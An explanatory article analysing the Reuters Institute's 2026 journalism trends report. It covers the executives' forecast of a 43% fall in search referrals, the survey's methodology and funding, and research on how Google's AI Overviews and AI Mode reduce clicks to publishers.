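# The Reuters Institute's 2026 journalism trends report and its forecast of a 43% fall in search traffic

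## What the report says and how readers reach news sites

News executives expect visits to their websites from search engines to fall by 43% within three years. This is the average forecast from 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries and territories, surveyed for *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), the current edition of the Reuters Institute's yearly report on where the news business is heading. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers already fell by 40% in the year to July 2026, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026).

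Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the institute and a digital media consultant, wrote the trends report for people who run news organisations. Much of it covers what they fear and how they plan to respond. Oxford's archive holds the report under a slightly shorter title, *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* (Newman, 2026), with a publication date of 12 January 2026.

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is a research centre in the University of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, not a branch of the Reuters news agency. Its core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charity of the company that owns the agency, and the institute says this is why it has the Reuters name. The foundation has supported it since it opened in November 2006. The institute also receives money from academic funders, non-profits and industry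 partners.

The institute also runs a much larger survey of the public, which is easy to confuse with the trends report. For the trends report, Newman asks executives what they expect and intend. For the public survey, researchers ask people in 48 markets how they get their news. Its latest results are in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The two may not agree about search, because executives are forecasting traffic while readers are describing their own habits.

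### The routes to a news page

Publishers mostly count their online audience in page views. Each time a page loads counts as one view, so a person who opens a newspaper's homepage and then reads two articles produces three. Analytics companies also record where each visit began. A visit that begins with a click on a search result is called a search referral. One of these companies, Chartbeat, supplied the trends report with figures from more than 2,500 news sites, and its measurements appear in most discussions of the subject.

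Some readers go directly to a publisher by typing in its site's address, opening a bookmark or tapping its app. Newsletters are nearly as direct, since the publisher holds the list of email addresses and decides what to send and when. Publishers value these routes because no other company can cut them off. But in the 2026 survey of the public, 51% of respondents used news organisations' own websites and apps, down 12 percentage points from 2020.

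On every other route, another company chooses which stories a person sees. Search is the most familiar of these routes. Someone types a question or a name, Google ranks the pages that might answer it, and the person picks one. The industry calls the unpaid results "organic" search to distinguish them from advertisements.

Google Discover is a feed of recommended articles on phones. Readers can scroll through it and tap whatever looks interesting without searching for anything. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, the feed appears in Google's mobile apps and its Android operating system. Discover gets less public attention than search but probably sends news sites more visits. In the Chartbeat data that Newman used, Google Search sent news sites 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT did, and Search and Discover together sent 1,300 times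 as many, so Discover accounted for more than half of the Google total.

Social media bring readers through links in posts. This route has narrowed, partly because the big networks now fill their feeds with video, which leaves less room for links. Tobitt reports that by November 2025 referrals from Facebook stood 43% below their level of May 2023, and those from X 46% below. (The Facebook figure is a measurement of the past. It matches the 43% forecast for search only by coincidence.)

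The newest way readers reach news sites is through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. A person who asks about a news event gets a written reply, with the sources behind a small button. Each week, 10% of the public now use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. The ratio of 500 to one suggests that very little of this use leads to visits to news sites.

### Why publishers came to depend on search

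For about two decades, publishers and Google had an unwritten bargain. Tom's Guide's *What is Google Zero* says that websites produced material, Google helped people find it, and the websites received visitors, advertising revenue and subscribers in return. The visits were free to publishers, apart from the work of writing the page and making it easy to find, and some visitors came back or eventually paid for a subscription.

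News organisations organised their work around search. Search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and labelling pages so that they rank high in search results, became a newsroom job with its own specialists. Two of them, Shelby Blackley and Jessie Willms, started an industry newsletter in 2021 to teach SEO to journalists. Newsrooms also published articles that answered common searches, such as travel guides, product reviews and guides to the night's television, which could keep drawing visitors with little further work. Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, describes a time when publishers built entire business models on clicks from Google's first page.

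As social media declined as a source of traffic, publishers that had once spread their risk across Google, Facebook and Twitter came to rely heavily on Google. By July 2025, search was sending publishers nearly three times as much traffic as social media, according to Axios' *Publishers race against Google Zero doomsday clock* (2025).

Dependence on search varies between publishers. An upmarket newspaper with many subscribers who come to it directly can lose search visits and still see a way to long-term profit. A site that relies on advertising, and therefore on page views, is much less able to absorb the loss. Some in the trade also no longer think they have a bargain with Google. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) quotes a remark from Blackley's newsletter that "Google is not a partner but a competitor." A month later, one publisher's head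 of audience told Digiday, for *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*, that the company had stopped counting Google as a primary referrer.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and "Google Zero"

The change behind these remarks is that Google now answers many questions itself. It does so in two ways.

An AI Overview is a machine-written summary that Google places on its results page, usually above the links. Google began adding these summaries in 2024, and they appeared on about 10% of results pages in the United States when the trends report came out. Readers who want more can still scroll down and click the ordinary links.

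AI Mode, Google's conversational search, goes further by replacing the list of links with a written answer, to which the user can reply with another question. The answer still includes links as supporting material. AI Mode began as a separate tab that users had to choose, and by the time of the trends report Google offered it in 120 markets. In May 2026 Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that more than a billion people were using AI Mode each month, and that anyone reading an AI Overview could now ask a follow-up question and move straight into AI Mode. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) presents the two as a single search experience. However, the trade site PPC Land noted at the time that AI Mode had not become the default, and a plain query still brings up a page of results.

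Both features relate to what the trade calls a zero-click search, in which the user does not click through to any website. The user may be satisfied, but the publisher whose article supplied the answer gets no visit, and so no chance to show an advertisement or offer a subscription.

Publishers can therefore lose search referrals while people search as much as ever, and this seems to be roughly what is happening. Google reported in May 2026 that queries had reached a record in the previous quarter. In the institute's survey of the public, the share of people who mainly come to news through search held steady among older respondents and fell three percentage points among those under 35. However, an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified in a 2025 antitrust case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought AI tools were the likely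 cause. If Cue was right, publishers also lose some readers who never reach Google's results page.

The industry calls the worst outcome "Google Zero", a term Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge coined in 2024. CJR quotes Patel defining it as the point at which Google "simply stops sending traffic" to websites other than its own. Others use it more loosely, for any world in which Google keeps most users on its own pages. The executives are not predicting Google Zero in Patel's sense, since a 43% fall would leave 57 of every 100 search visits. Newman calls the forecast "not quite 'Google Zero'", though still a substantial blow.

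### The argument and the main findings

Newman writes about news creators as much as about search. These are people who publish news or commentary to a personal following on platforms such as YouTube or TikTok. Vitus "V" Spehar, for example, films news videos for millions of followers. Some creators are trained journalists, but many are not. In the institute's survey of the public, 27% of respondents got at least some news from creators who focus on it. People who watch a creator's news video usually get the news without opening a publisher's page.

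In the Reuters Institute's trends report, Newman argues that news organisations are caught between generative AI and creators. News organisations used to gather and deliver information while also holding the public's attention. Generative AI, software that writes text and makes images on request, can now find, condense and deliver information more efficiently than a news site can. Creators win attention because many people find a personality more relevant and more authentic than an institution. Newman expects pressure from both to increase in 2026, and calls them "twin threats" in *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, an article for the trade magazine InPublishing. In *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, an announcement from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, Newman adds that "tech platforms do not hold all the cards", since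 people still want reliable news and expert analysis, and AI will struggle to copy good storytelling.

Besides the forecast for search, the main results of the survey are these:

- 38% of the executives are confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead, while 53% are confident about their own business.
- They plan more original investigations, reporting from the scene and analysis. They plan less general news and less practical advice of the kind a chatbot can give.
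- Among outside platforms, YouTube will get the largest increase in effort. Facebook, X and traditional search optimisation will get less.
- 20% expect substantial income from AI companies that pay to use their content, 49% expect a minor contribution, and another 20% expect nothing.
- 75% think that "agentic" tools, AI software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, will have a large or very large effect on the news industry.
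- 44% describe the results of AI projects in their own newsrooms as promising and 42% as limited. Two-thirds say that AI has saved no jobs so far.
- 70% worry that creators are taking time and attention away from publishers' work, and 76% will try to get their own staff to behave more like creators.

The 43% forecast comes from the executives surveyed, but the trends report also contains predictions based on Newman's own judgement. Each of its nine chapters discusses a theme and then gives his predictions for the year. For example, he suggests that a sitting national leader might start a podcast or a YouTube show in 2026, which is not based on any survey question.

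## How the survey produced the 43% figure

The forecast of a 43% fall is the average of 268 answers that executives gave to one question in an online survey. It does not come from a model of search traffic or from extrapolating past data, though some of the executives may have had their own company's projections in mind. How far the forecast can be trusted depends on who the executives were and on what averaging does to very different answers.

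### Who answered

The 280 executives completed the survey between 18 November and 20 December 2025, according to Newman's methodology note in the Reuters Institute's trends report. Only invited people could take part. They held senior editorial, commercial or product jobs at traditional or digital-born publishing companies and had some responsibility for digital or wider media strategy. The respondents were 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, 51 heads of digital or innovation, and 101 people in various other posts.

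Of the survey's respondents, 52% worked for organisations with a background in print, 22% for digital-born brands, 19% for broadcasters and about 7% for news agencies and other media. Most came from the UK, the rest of Europe and the US, but some were in Vietnam, Kenya or Uruguay.

Newman calls the respondents "select industry leaders, not a representative sample". A margin of error estimates how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the average of the whole population. Newman did not draw a random sample, so a margin of error for the 43% would be meaningless. He also does not state how many invitations went out, so outsiders cannot tell how many people declined, or whether those who declined were less worried about search than those who replied.

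Such a group is still worth asking, because many of them see their company's traffic figures, which most journalists do not, and decide what the company does next. If they expect search to shrink, they will move money and staff away from it, whether they are right or wrong.

The timing may have affected the answers. Google began a major update to its ranking system on 11 December and took 18 days to complete it, so anyone who answered in the last ten days of the survey did so while rankings were shifting. PPC Land describes an operator of four news sites whose traffic from Google Discover fell from more than 100,000 clicks a day to zero. Newman doesn't break down the answers by date, so readers can't tell whether the late ones were more pessimistic. All the answers came before May 2026, when Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode.

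### The question and the slider

In question 5, the executives estimated "how traffic from search engines might have changed in three years time" by moving an on-screen slider that ran from +100%, a doubling of search traffic, to -100%, the loss of all of it. Twelve of the 280 gave no answer.

The question does not specify whose traffic the executives should think about. Newman treats the answers as forecasts for their own companies, which is the natural reading, but a few people may have had the whole industry in mind. The question also does not mention Google or AI, so an executive who expected a fall because the company was about to stop publishing recipes would have moved the slider in the same direction as one who feared AI Overviews. It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine here.

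Sliders can shift answers a little. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments that Melanie Brucks of Columbia University and Jonathan Levav of Stanford ran with nearly 23,000 participants. In the first, half the participants dragged a slider and half clicked a button on a scale. Those who dragged tended to give answers closer to the slider's starting point. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated "I am bossy" at 3.77 on average, against 4.02 for those who clicked. When the researchers started the slider at the right-hand end, answers moved to the right. According to Brucks, people make up their minds while they drag, so they give more thought to the options they pass on the way.

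If Newman's slider started at zero, in the middle, this effect would have pulled answers towards "no change" and made the forecast slightly too mild. The trends report does not give the starting position. The difference of 0.25 in the example is about 3.6% of the distance from 1 to 8. The same share of a 200-point scale is about seven points, though this is a crude conversion. A shift of that size could make the 43% figure inexact, but it is far too small to turn an expected fall into an expected rise.

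Asking people to type a number instead of using a slider also has faults. Simas (2024), in *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, gave people 15 questions with answers from 0 to 100, some of them estimates of percentages. One group used sliders and the other typed. The slider group gave higher numbers on nearly every question. But the typing group tended to give round numbers, using about 8 different answers across the 15 questions, compared with 11 in the slider group. They were also less accurate on six of the nine questions that had a checkable answer. The finding about higher numbers is hard to apply to question 5, because it isn't clear which end of a scale from +100% to -100% people would treat as the high one. But the accuracy results give some support to Newman's choice of a slider.

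### The spread behind the average

The executives' forecasts varied widely. A few expected to lose less than 20% of their search traffic, while around a fifth, or roughly 54 people, expected to lose more than 75%. Discussing the results on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, Newman describes many pessimists at one end of the range and, at the other, publishers that already have strong relationships with their readers.

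The most pessimistic fifth of the executives must have expected an average loss of between 75% and 100%, which accounts for roughly 15 to 20 of the 43 percentage points. For the whole group to average 43%, the other four-fifths must have expected an average loss of roughly 29% to 35%. Most of the executives therefore probably expected a loss smaller than 43%.

A median would have shown this more directly. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and a group of extreme answers at one end moves it much less than it moves the mean. Newman published no median. It was probably below 43% and may have been in the thirties, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. By contrast, Kint (2025), in *Facts*, reported that Google referrals to members of Digital Content Next, an American trade association for publishers, fell by a median of 10% from the year before over an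 eight-week period.

The mean also doesn't show how much the executives agreed. It would be 43% if they had all given that answer, or if half had answered 10% and the other half 76%. With a split like that, half the companies would face a nuisance and the other half a crisis, rather than all facing the same problem. The real answers lie between these two extremes, so a typical competitor may not be planning for a loss of 43%.

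The 43% figure also has no earlier equivalent. The previous edition, *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025), reported that 74% of 326 news leaders were worried about declining search traffic. That is the share who were worried, not the size of the fall they expected, so comparing the two editions cannot show whether executives now expect bigger losses than they did a year earlier.

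### What the forecast implies for each year

Most traffic data come as yearly changes, so it helps to convert the forecast into a yearly rate. A 43% fall leaves 57% of the original visits after three years. If the same proportion of visits survives each year, that proportion multiplied by itself three times must equal 0.57:

0.57^(1/3) ≈ 0.829

A 43% fall over three years is equivalent to a fall of about 17% a year. A site that starts with 100 search visits would have 83 after one year, 69 after two and 57 after three. Dividing 43 by three gives about 14%, which is too low because each year's fall applies to a smaller number of visits than the last. Three annual falls of 14.3% would reduce traffic by only 37%.

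The steady rate is a simplification, because Newman asked only about the end point, and traffic could drop sharply in the first year and then level off. Chartbeat measured a 33% fall in Google Search traffic in the year to November 2025, the month the survey opened. Three more years at that pace would have cut search visits by about 70%. On average, then, the executives expected the decline to slow to about half its recent pace. The 40% drop in Google referrals in the year to July 2026 suggests that it has not slowed yet.

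*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports a forecast based on traffic data instead of executives' expectations. It comes from the AOP, a British association of online publishers, and covers eight large publishing groups. Visits from Google's unpaid results fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. If they kept falling at that rate, Google would be delivering half as many page views by the third quarter of 2027. Unlike the executives' forecast, this projection starts from a measured decline, but it extends one quarter's change over more than two years, and some of the drop may have been seasonal. The executives could allow for changes not reflected in past data, such as a product that Google had announced but not yet released.

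### Why the average is not a forecast for total search traffic

Newman's average counts every answer equally, whether it came from a national broadcaster or a small local website. It describes what the executives expect on average, which can differ widely from the actual change in total visits from search engines to news sites.

Suppose there are only three publishers. Between them they receive 100 million search visits a month, and their executives make these forecasts:

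| Invented publisher | Search visits now (millions) | Expected fall | Search visits in three years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 20% | 64 |
| Medium | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| Small | 5 | 75% | 1.25 |
| All three | 100 | 29% | 71.25 |

The plain average of the three forecasts is 52%. But if all three executives are exactly right, total search visits fall by only 29%, because the publisher with most of the visits expects to lose the smallest share of them. A survey could accurately report that "publishers expect a 52% fall", but a reader who took this as a forecast for total search visits to news sites would greatly overestimate the loss.

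The plain average can also understate the total loss. If the large publisher expected to lose 75% and the small one 20%, the plain average would still be 47.5%, but total visits would fall by 70%.

Recent data suggest that the first case is closer to reality. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat figures showing that, over two years, search referrals fell 60% for small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% for medium-sized publishers and 22% for large ones (more than 100,000). If the executives' expectations follow the same pattern, the 43% overstates the fall they foresee in total search traffic. But Newman does not break the answers down by company size, and the sample includes some of the world's leading media companies, so nobody can calculate a properly weighted figure from what the institute has published.

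### An expectation, and only about search

The 43% figure is what the surveyed executives expect to happen. They may well be right, but they were looking at much the same traffic data as everyone else, so their forecast is not independent evidence of a decline. Some coverage has treated it as evidence anyway. PPC Land, for example, reported that the survey "confirms" that the decline in Google traffic shows no sign of reversing. The forecast is easy to mistake for a measurement because Newman prints it in the same chapter as Chartbeat's traffic data. In the podcast he separates the two, describing the survey result as "about expectation" before turning to Chartbeat for what is "actually" happening.

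An even more common slip is to drop the word "search". PPC Land wrote that media leaders expect to lose "nearly half their remaining traffic". Tobitt, in an otherwise careful article, wrote in one sentence that respondents expect "traffic" to fall by 43%. Newman himself told the podcast's host that publishers expect to lose "about 40% of their traffic".

For most publishers, total traffic would fall much less than search traffic. A site that gets 30% of its visits from search would lose about 13% of its total visits if search traffic fell 43% and nothing else changed. Chartbeat's figures show a similar gap. According to Axios, page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, while average weekly page views from all sources fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Axios calls a dip of that size normal and attributes it partly to a quieter year for elections. Direct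 visits and clicks between pages on the same site made up for some of the lost search traffic.

The forecast also does not isolate the effect of AI, although Newman discusses it mainly in connection with AI Overviews. In the podcast, he says it is very hard to tell how much of the fall Chartbeat has already measured is due to Google's AI features and how much to changes in its ranking system. The executives would have had the same difficulty, and question 5 did not ask them to separate the two causes.

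### Google's funding and Newman's consulting work

According to the trends report, the institute published it with support from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism. Google therefore helped pay for a study in which one of the main findings concerns Google's main product.

Google funds the trends report through a larger grant. Under an agreement announced in 2015, it has supported the institute's Digital News Report, a survey of the public, and the related Digital News Project, the series that includes the trends report. The Reuters Institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support* values the extension to August 2026 at $2.07 million, including a contribution from YouTube, which Google owns. A further extension, to August 2027, is worth $2.16 million, according to the institute's *Google, YouTube and Oxford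 University agree to extension of support*. Neither announcement gives the trends report's share, which is probably small, since a survey of the public in dozens of countries costs far more than an online questionnaire for 280 executives.

Google supplied at least 30% of the Reuters Institute's income in 2024–25. According to its funding page, the institute had a turnover of about £3.9 million that year. The page lists contributors in bands. The Google News Initiative is the only one in the band above £1 million, and YouTube, which Google owns, gave between £200,000 and £500,000. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the core funder, was in the same band as YouTube, but it is the only funder with a role in the institute's governance. News organisations also contribute, among them BBC News, Nikkei and the Swiss publisher Ringier, which each gave between £10,000 and £50,000. The institute therefore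 takes money from both sides of the dispute over search traffic, though much more from Google's side.

Nothing in these disclosures suggests that Google chose the questions or influenced the analysis. Google is also unlikely to want to commission a forecast that search engines will send publishers 43% fewer visits. Readers should know about the funding, but it is no reason to adjust the number up or down.

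Newman's consulting is also disclosed. His biography in the trends report mentions "working actively with news companies on product, audience, and business strategies", as does the institute's page for the podcast. News companies worried about search may buy advice about it, so a sceptic could see a conflict of interest. His consulting and his almost 20 years of writing yearly predictions probably also help explain why so many senior people answer his questions. The biography names no clients, and outsiders cannot check whether any were among the 280. Any conflict would matter less for the 43% than for Newman's own predictions, because his judgement could affect the average mainly through the choice of whom to invite.

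## How AI answers reduce clicks to websites

The executives' forecast did not specify how much of the expected fall would come from AI. Researchers can better estimate AI's effect by comparing what people click when Google shows them a written summary with what they click when it doesn't. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in January and February 2026. Their paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), estimates that AI Overviews reduce clicks by about 40% on searches where they appear. The loss across all searches is smaller because many produce no overview.

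### One search, step by step

Suppose someone types "how do tariffs work" into Google, a question that many news sites have answered in explainers.

Google first decides whether to show an AI Overview. It says it shows one when a generated answer would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer's quality. It holds back on topics it considers sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing. Google does not publish the exact rules, so outsiders infer them by sending it many queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 queries and received an overview for 84% of those that began with "how". The tariff question would very probably trigger one.

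Google then retrieves web pages related to the question, and a version of its Gemini language model writes a summary from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google argues that a model working from retrieved pages invents fewer facts than one relying on its training alone. The summary links to its sources, typically eight in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected. About 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so ranking well is neither necessary nor sufficient for being cited. The five most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today, which together received a fifth of all citations.

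The summary does not always match its sources, and readers who never open them are unlikely to notice. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had an AI model check each one against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. Usually they did not mention the point, but in 2.7% of cases they contradicted it. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

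Google usually places the overview above everything else on the page. In spring 2025, desktop users saw up to three sources beside the text, with a button for the rest. On phones, readers might see no sources until they tapped "Show more".

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined what 900 American adults did after seeing Google results in March 2025. When the page included an AI overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on 1%. On 26% of visits, they closed the browser or left it for at least a few seconds. On the rest, they searched again or went to a site that was not among the results.

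An AI overview may give a reader enough information about tariffs, for example, that they don't need to open a publisher's explainer. It also pushes the ordinary links down the page, so a reader who would have clicked the top result may not scroll far enough to see it.

### AI Mode and chatbots

AI Mode has no list of results, so users have fewer chances to click through to a website. If someone follows up by asking which countries pay the highest tariffs, an ordinary search loads a new page of links, while AI Mode mainly produces more text.

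Chatbots such as ChatGPT work in much the same way but outside Google, so their users never reach its results page. The Decoder reported that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of the public, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap is partly due to how few people use chatbots for news, because the percentages cover all respondents, not just each tool's users. The number of visits chatbots send to news sites also doesn't measure how many they prevent.

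### How often overviews appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from about 10% of searches to more than 40%. They seem to differ mostly because they are based on different sets of queries.

| Source | Period | Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | 68,879 queries typed by 900 US adults | 18% |
| Reuters Institute trends report | Published January 2026 | US results pages | About 10% |
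| Agarwal and Sen, revised version | January–February 2026 | 68,089 searches by 770 US desktop users | 41% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending US queries | 13.7% |

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists searches that are popular or rising fast. Sport accounted for 51% of them, and many were only two words long, perhaps the name of a team or player. An overview appeared for 3.4% of two-word queries and 64.7% of questions, but fewer than one query in twelve was a question. Agarwal and Sen recorded their participants' own searches, 71% of which sought information. Their 41% is probably the better guide to ordinary desktop use in the United States, and Xu and colleagues' 13.7% to what is trending on a given day.

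For news publishers, the subject of a search matters as much as its form. Newman wrote in InPublishing that Google had "largely exempted" hard news queries from overviews, perhaps because of the risk of invented facts. The spring measurements broadly support this. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of trending queries about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 26.6% for health, 39.9% for science and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. But the exemption has limits, since overviews appeared for 32% of all queries in the sample on 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission, more than twice the average.

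Google has since brought news links into some overviews. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, cites data from July 2026 on British searches for trending news topics. Among results that had a Top Stories box, Google's row of news headlines, a sizeable minority had the box inside the overview. This share covers only results with that box, so it isn't comparable with the 7.5% for politics. Still, publishers can no longer assume that breaking news will be free of overviews. News sites also publish recipes, health advice and explainers, which were never exempt.

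### An experiment that hid the overviews

Comparing searches with and without an AI overview can mislead, because Google chooses which searches get one. People may click less after asking a simple question, whether or not an overview appears. Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who would see overviews.

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and have enough recent browsing history to suggest that they used the computer for more than paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 entered the experiment. The researchers removed 19 people who rated search results for Google because their searches were not typical of the public,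 according to PPC Land.

Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension also assigned them to a group:

- The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview before they saw it and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For 295 people, it sent every search to AI Mode.

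More than 95% of participants in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure if there was one. This makes it unlikely that people clicked more because they knew what the researchers were looking for. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group that could not see it, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

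On these searches, people who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, while people for whom it was hidden made 0.62. Published summaries give the difference as 39.8%, and it is easy to read the number the wrong way round. It is the fall when overviews are shown, measured from the higher figure:

(0.62 − 0.37) / 0.62 ≈ 40%

The small difference from 39.8% comes from rounding. Hiding overviews raises clicks by a much larger percentage, about 68%, because the same gap of 0.25 clicks is measured from a lower base. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) states that overviews "reduce outbound organic clicks by 39.8%". The first version of the paper, from April 2026, had figures of 0.38 and 0.61, which give a fall of 38%. The researchers revised that number in June, but some later work still cites it.

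Searches ended without a click to an outside website 73% of the time with the overview and 54% of the time without it, a relative increase of 34.5%. On searches that would not have triggered an overview, the two groups clicked at statistically indistinguishable rates. If the extension had affected behaviour in some other way, such as by slowing the browser, a difference should have appeared in these searches too.

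The 0.37 figure already includes clicks on links inside the overview, because Agarwal and Sen counted every click from the page to an outside website. In an article for ProMarket, they put the share from overview citations at about 8% of all clicks, so the citations made up for only a small part of the loss.

Overviews did not lead people to search more, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Over the two weeks, control users averaged 98 searches each, and those without overviews averaged about five fewer, a difference chance could easily explain. In the April version, hiding overviews led to about 7.6 extra clicks per person over the two weeks, or roughly one every two days. That is a small change for one person, but it adds up across Google's billions of users.

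The effect depended on where Google put the AI overview. When it was at the top, hiding it raised clicks by 88%. When it was further down, hiding it made no measurable difference. The first ordinary result lost the most, receiving 0.12 clicks per search with an overview at the top instead of 0.23. Position may not fully explain the difference, because Google chooses where to put each overview and may place it lower on searches where people want links anyway. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of pushing links down, because hiding an overview removes the text and raises the links at the same time. It is therefore unclear how many clicks a page redesign could win back.

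Both groups in the experiment clicked about 0.02 sponsored links per search on affected queries, so Google lost no measurable advertising traffic while publishers lost visits. These clicks were so rare, though, that the experiment could easily have missed a small change. Figures from the search consultant Aleyda Solis, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026), suggest that clicks on shopping searches have moved from ordinary links to advertisements. Those figures do not come from an experiment and could partly reflect other changes to the page, such as more advertisements. The experiment could not test her finding properly because only about 12% of its searches were for buying or doing something.

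Participants also rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information they found and how easy it was to find. The two groups gave almost identical ratings, averaging roughly 4 out of 5. These ratings do not support the idea that readers benefit greatly from overviews while publishers lose traffic. They also do not show that overviews are useless, because a general rating after two weeks may not capture occasional savings of a few seconds, and people who did not notice that the overviews were gone were unlikely to miss them.

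The AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group across searches of all kinds. The AI Mode group was also less satisfied, by more than one point out of five. This result is less reliable than the others because many participants uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who left may have wanted links most, which would exaggerate the loss of clicks. But the researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which would make the loss look smaller.

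Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered their main measures the day before recruitment began, so they could not choose them afterwards to suit the results. They planned for about 1,500 participants and fell short, but had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how far the findings apply elsewhere, because the experiment covered only desktop computers in the United States and measured clicks to all websites, without a separate figure for news. The effect might be larger on phones, where a summary fills more of the screen.

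### Why other studies give different figures

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found a gap similar to the experiment's. Their participants clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one, about 47% less often. Both percentages are lower than Agarwal and Sen's figures because the Pew team recorded only what a person did next after each visit to a results page, and one search can involve several visits.

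The Pew researchers did not control who saw an overview and say they cannot claim cause and effect. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025, after the searches took place, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for differences between people.

Google's choice of which searches get overviews probably doesn't explain most of the gap that Pew measured, though that choice may have been different in 2025. In the experiment's April figures, when Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks and other searches averaged 0.66. Comparing the two kinds of search among control users would have shown a fall of 40%, close to the 38% from the randomised comparison.

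In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) of the University of Washington found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, so they compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, before and after that May.

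The average English article fell from 4,222 search visits a month to 3,559, which left 84.3% of the original number. But the German versions fell too, from 624 to 557, leaving 89.2%. If English articles would otherwise have followed the German pattern, the extra loss is:

1 − (0.843 / 0.892) ≈ 5.5%

The more exact figure for the fall is 5.45%, and a separate comparison with French articles gave 4.82%. These estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month. An earlier version of the study put the fall at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues and others have quoted.

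The Wikipedia estimate is an average over all search visits to the English articles, and overviews could not have affected most of those visits. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google showed overviews for only some queries, and the data include other search engines. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Google introduced overviews in other countries during the second half of 2024. The 39.8% figure describes only searches that triggered an overview in early 2026, so both results can be right.

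The Wikipedia estimate is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. It assumes that English and German visits would have kept moving in step, as they roughly did before May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the result would hold if later departures from this pattern were up to 40% as large as the largest earlier one, or 35% when the comparison is with French. A larger departure could overturn it. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, but it covered a shorter period and a less similar audience.

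The effect also varies by site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to other research in which Reddit communities gained comments after AI overviews arrived, possibly because Google cites Reddit so often. Wikipedia is also among the most cited sources, yet it lost visits. Neither is an ideal comparison for a news site, because news stories go out of date within hours, unlike encyclopedia articles.

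Ahrefs, which sells search analysis, estimated that overviews cut clicks to top-ranked pages by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. A large figure is plausible because the experiment found a fall of nearly half for the top result. Seer Interactive, another search analysis company, measured the click-through rate, the share of appearances in results that lead to a click. The rate was about 3.3% on searches without an overview, 2.1% for pages that an overview cited and 0.9% for pages it did not cite, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*. In the same data, the rate for overview searches rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, so the effect per search may not grow steadily.

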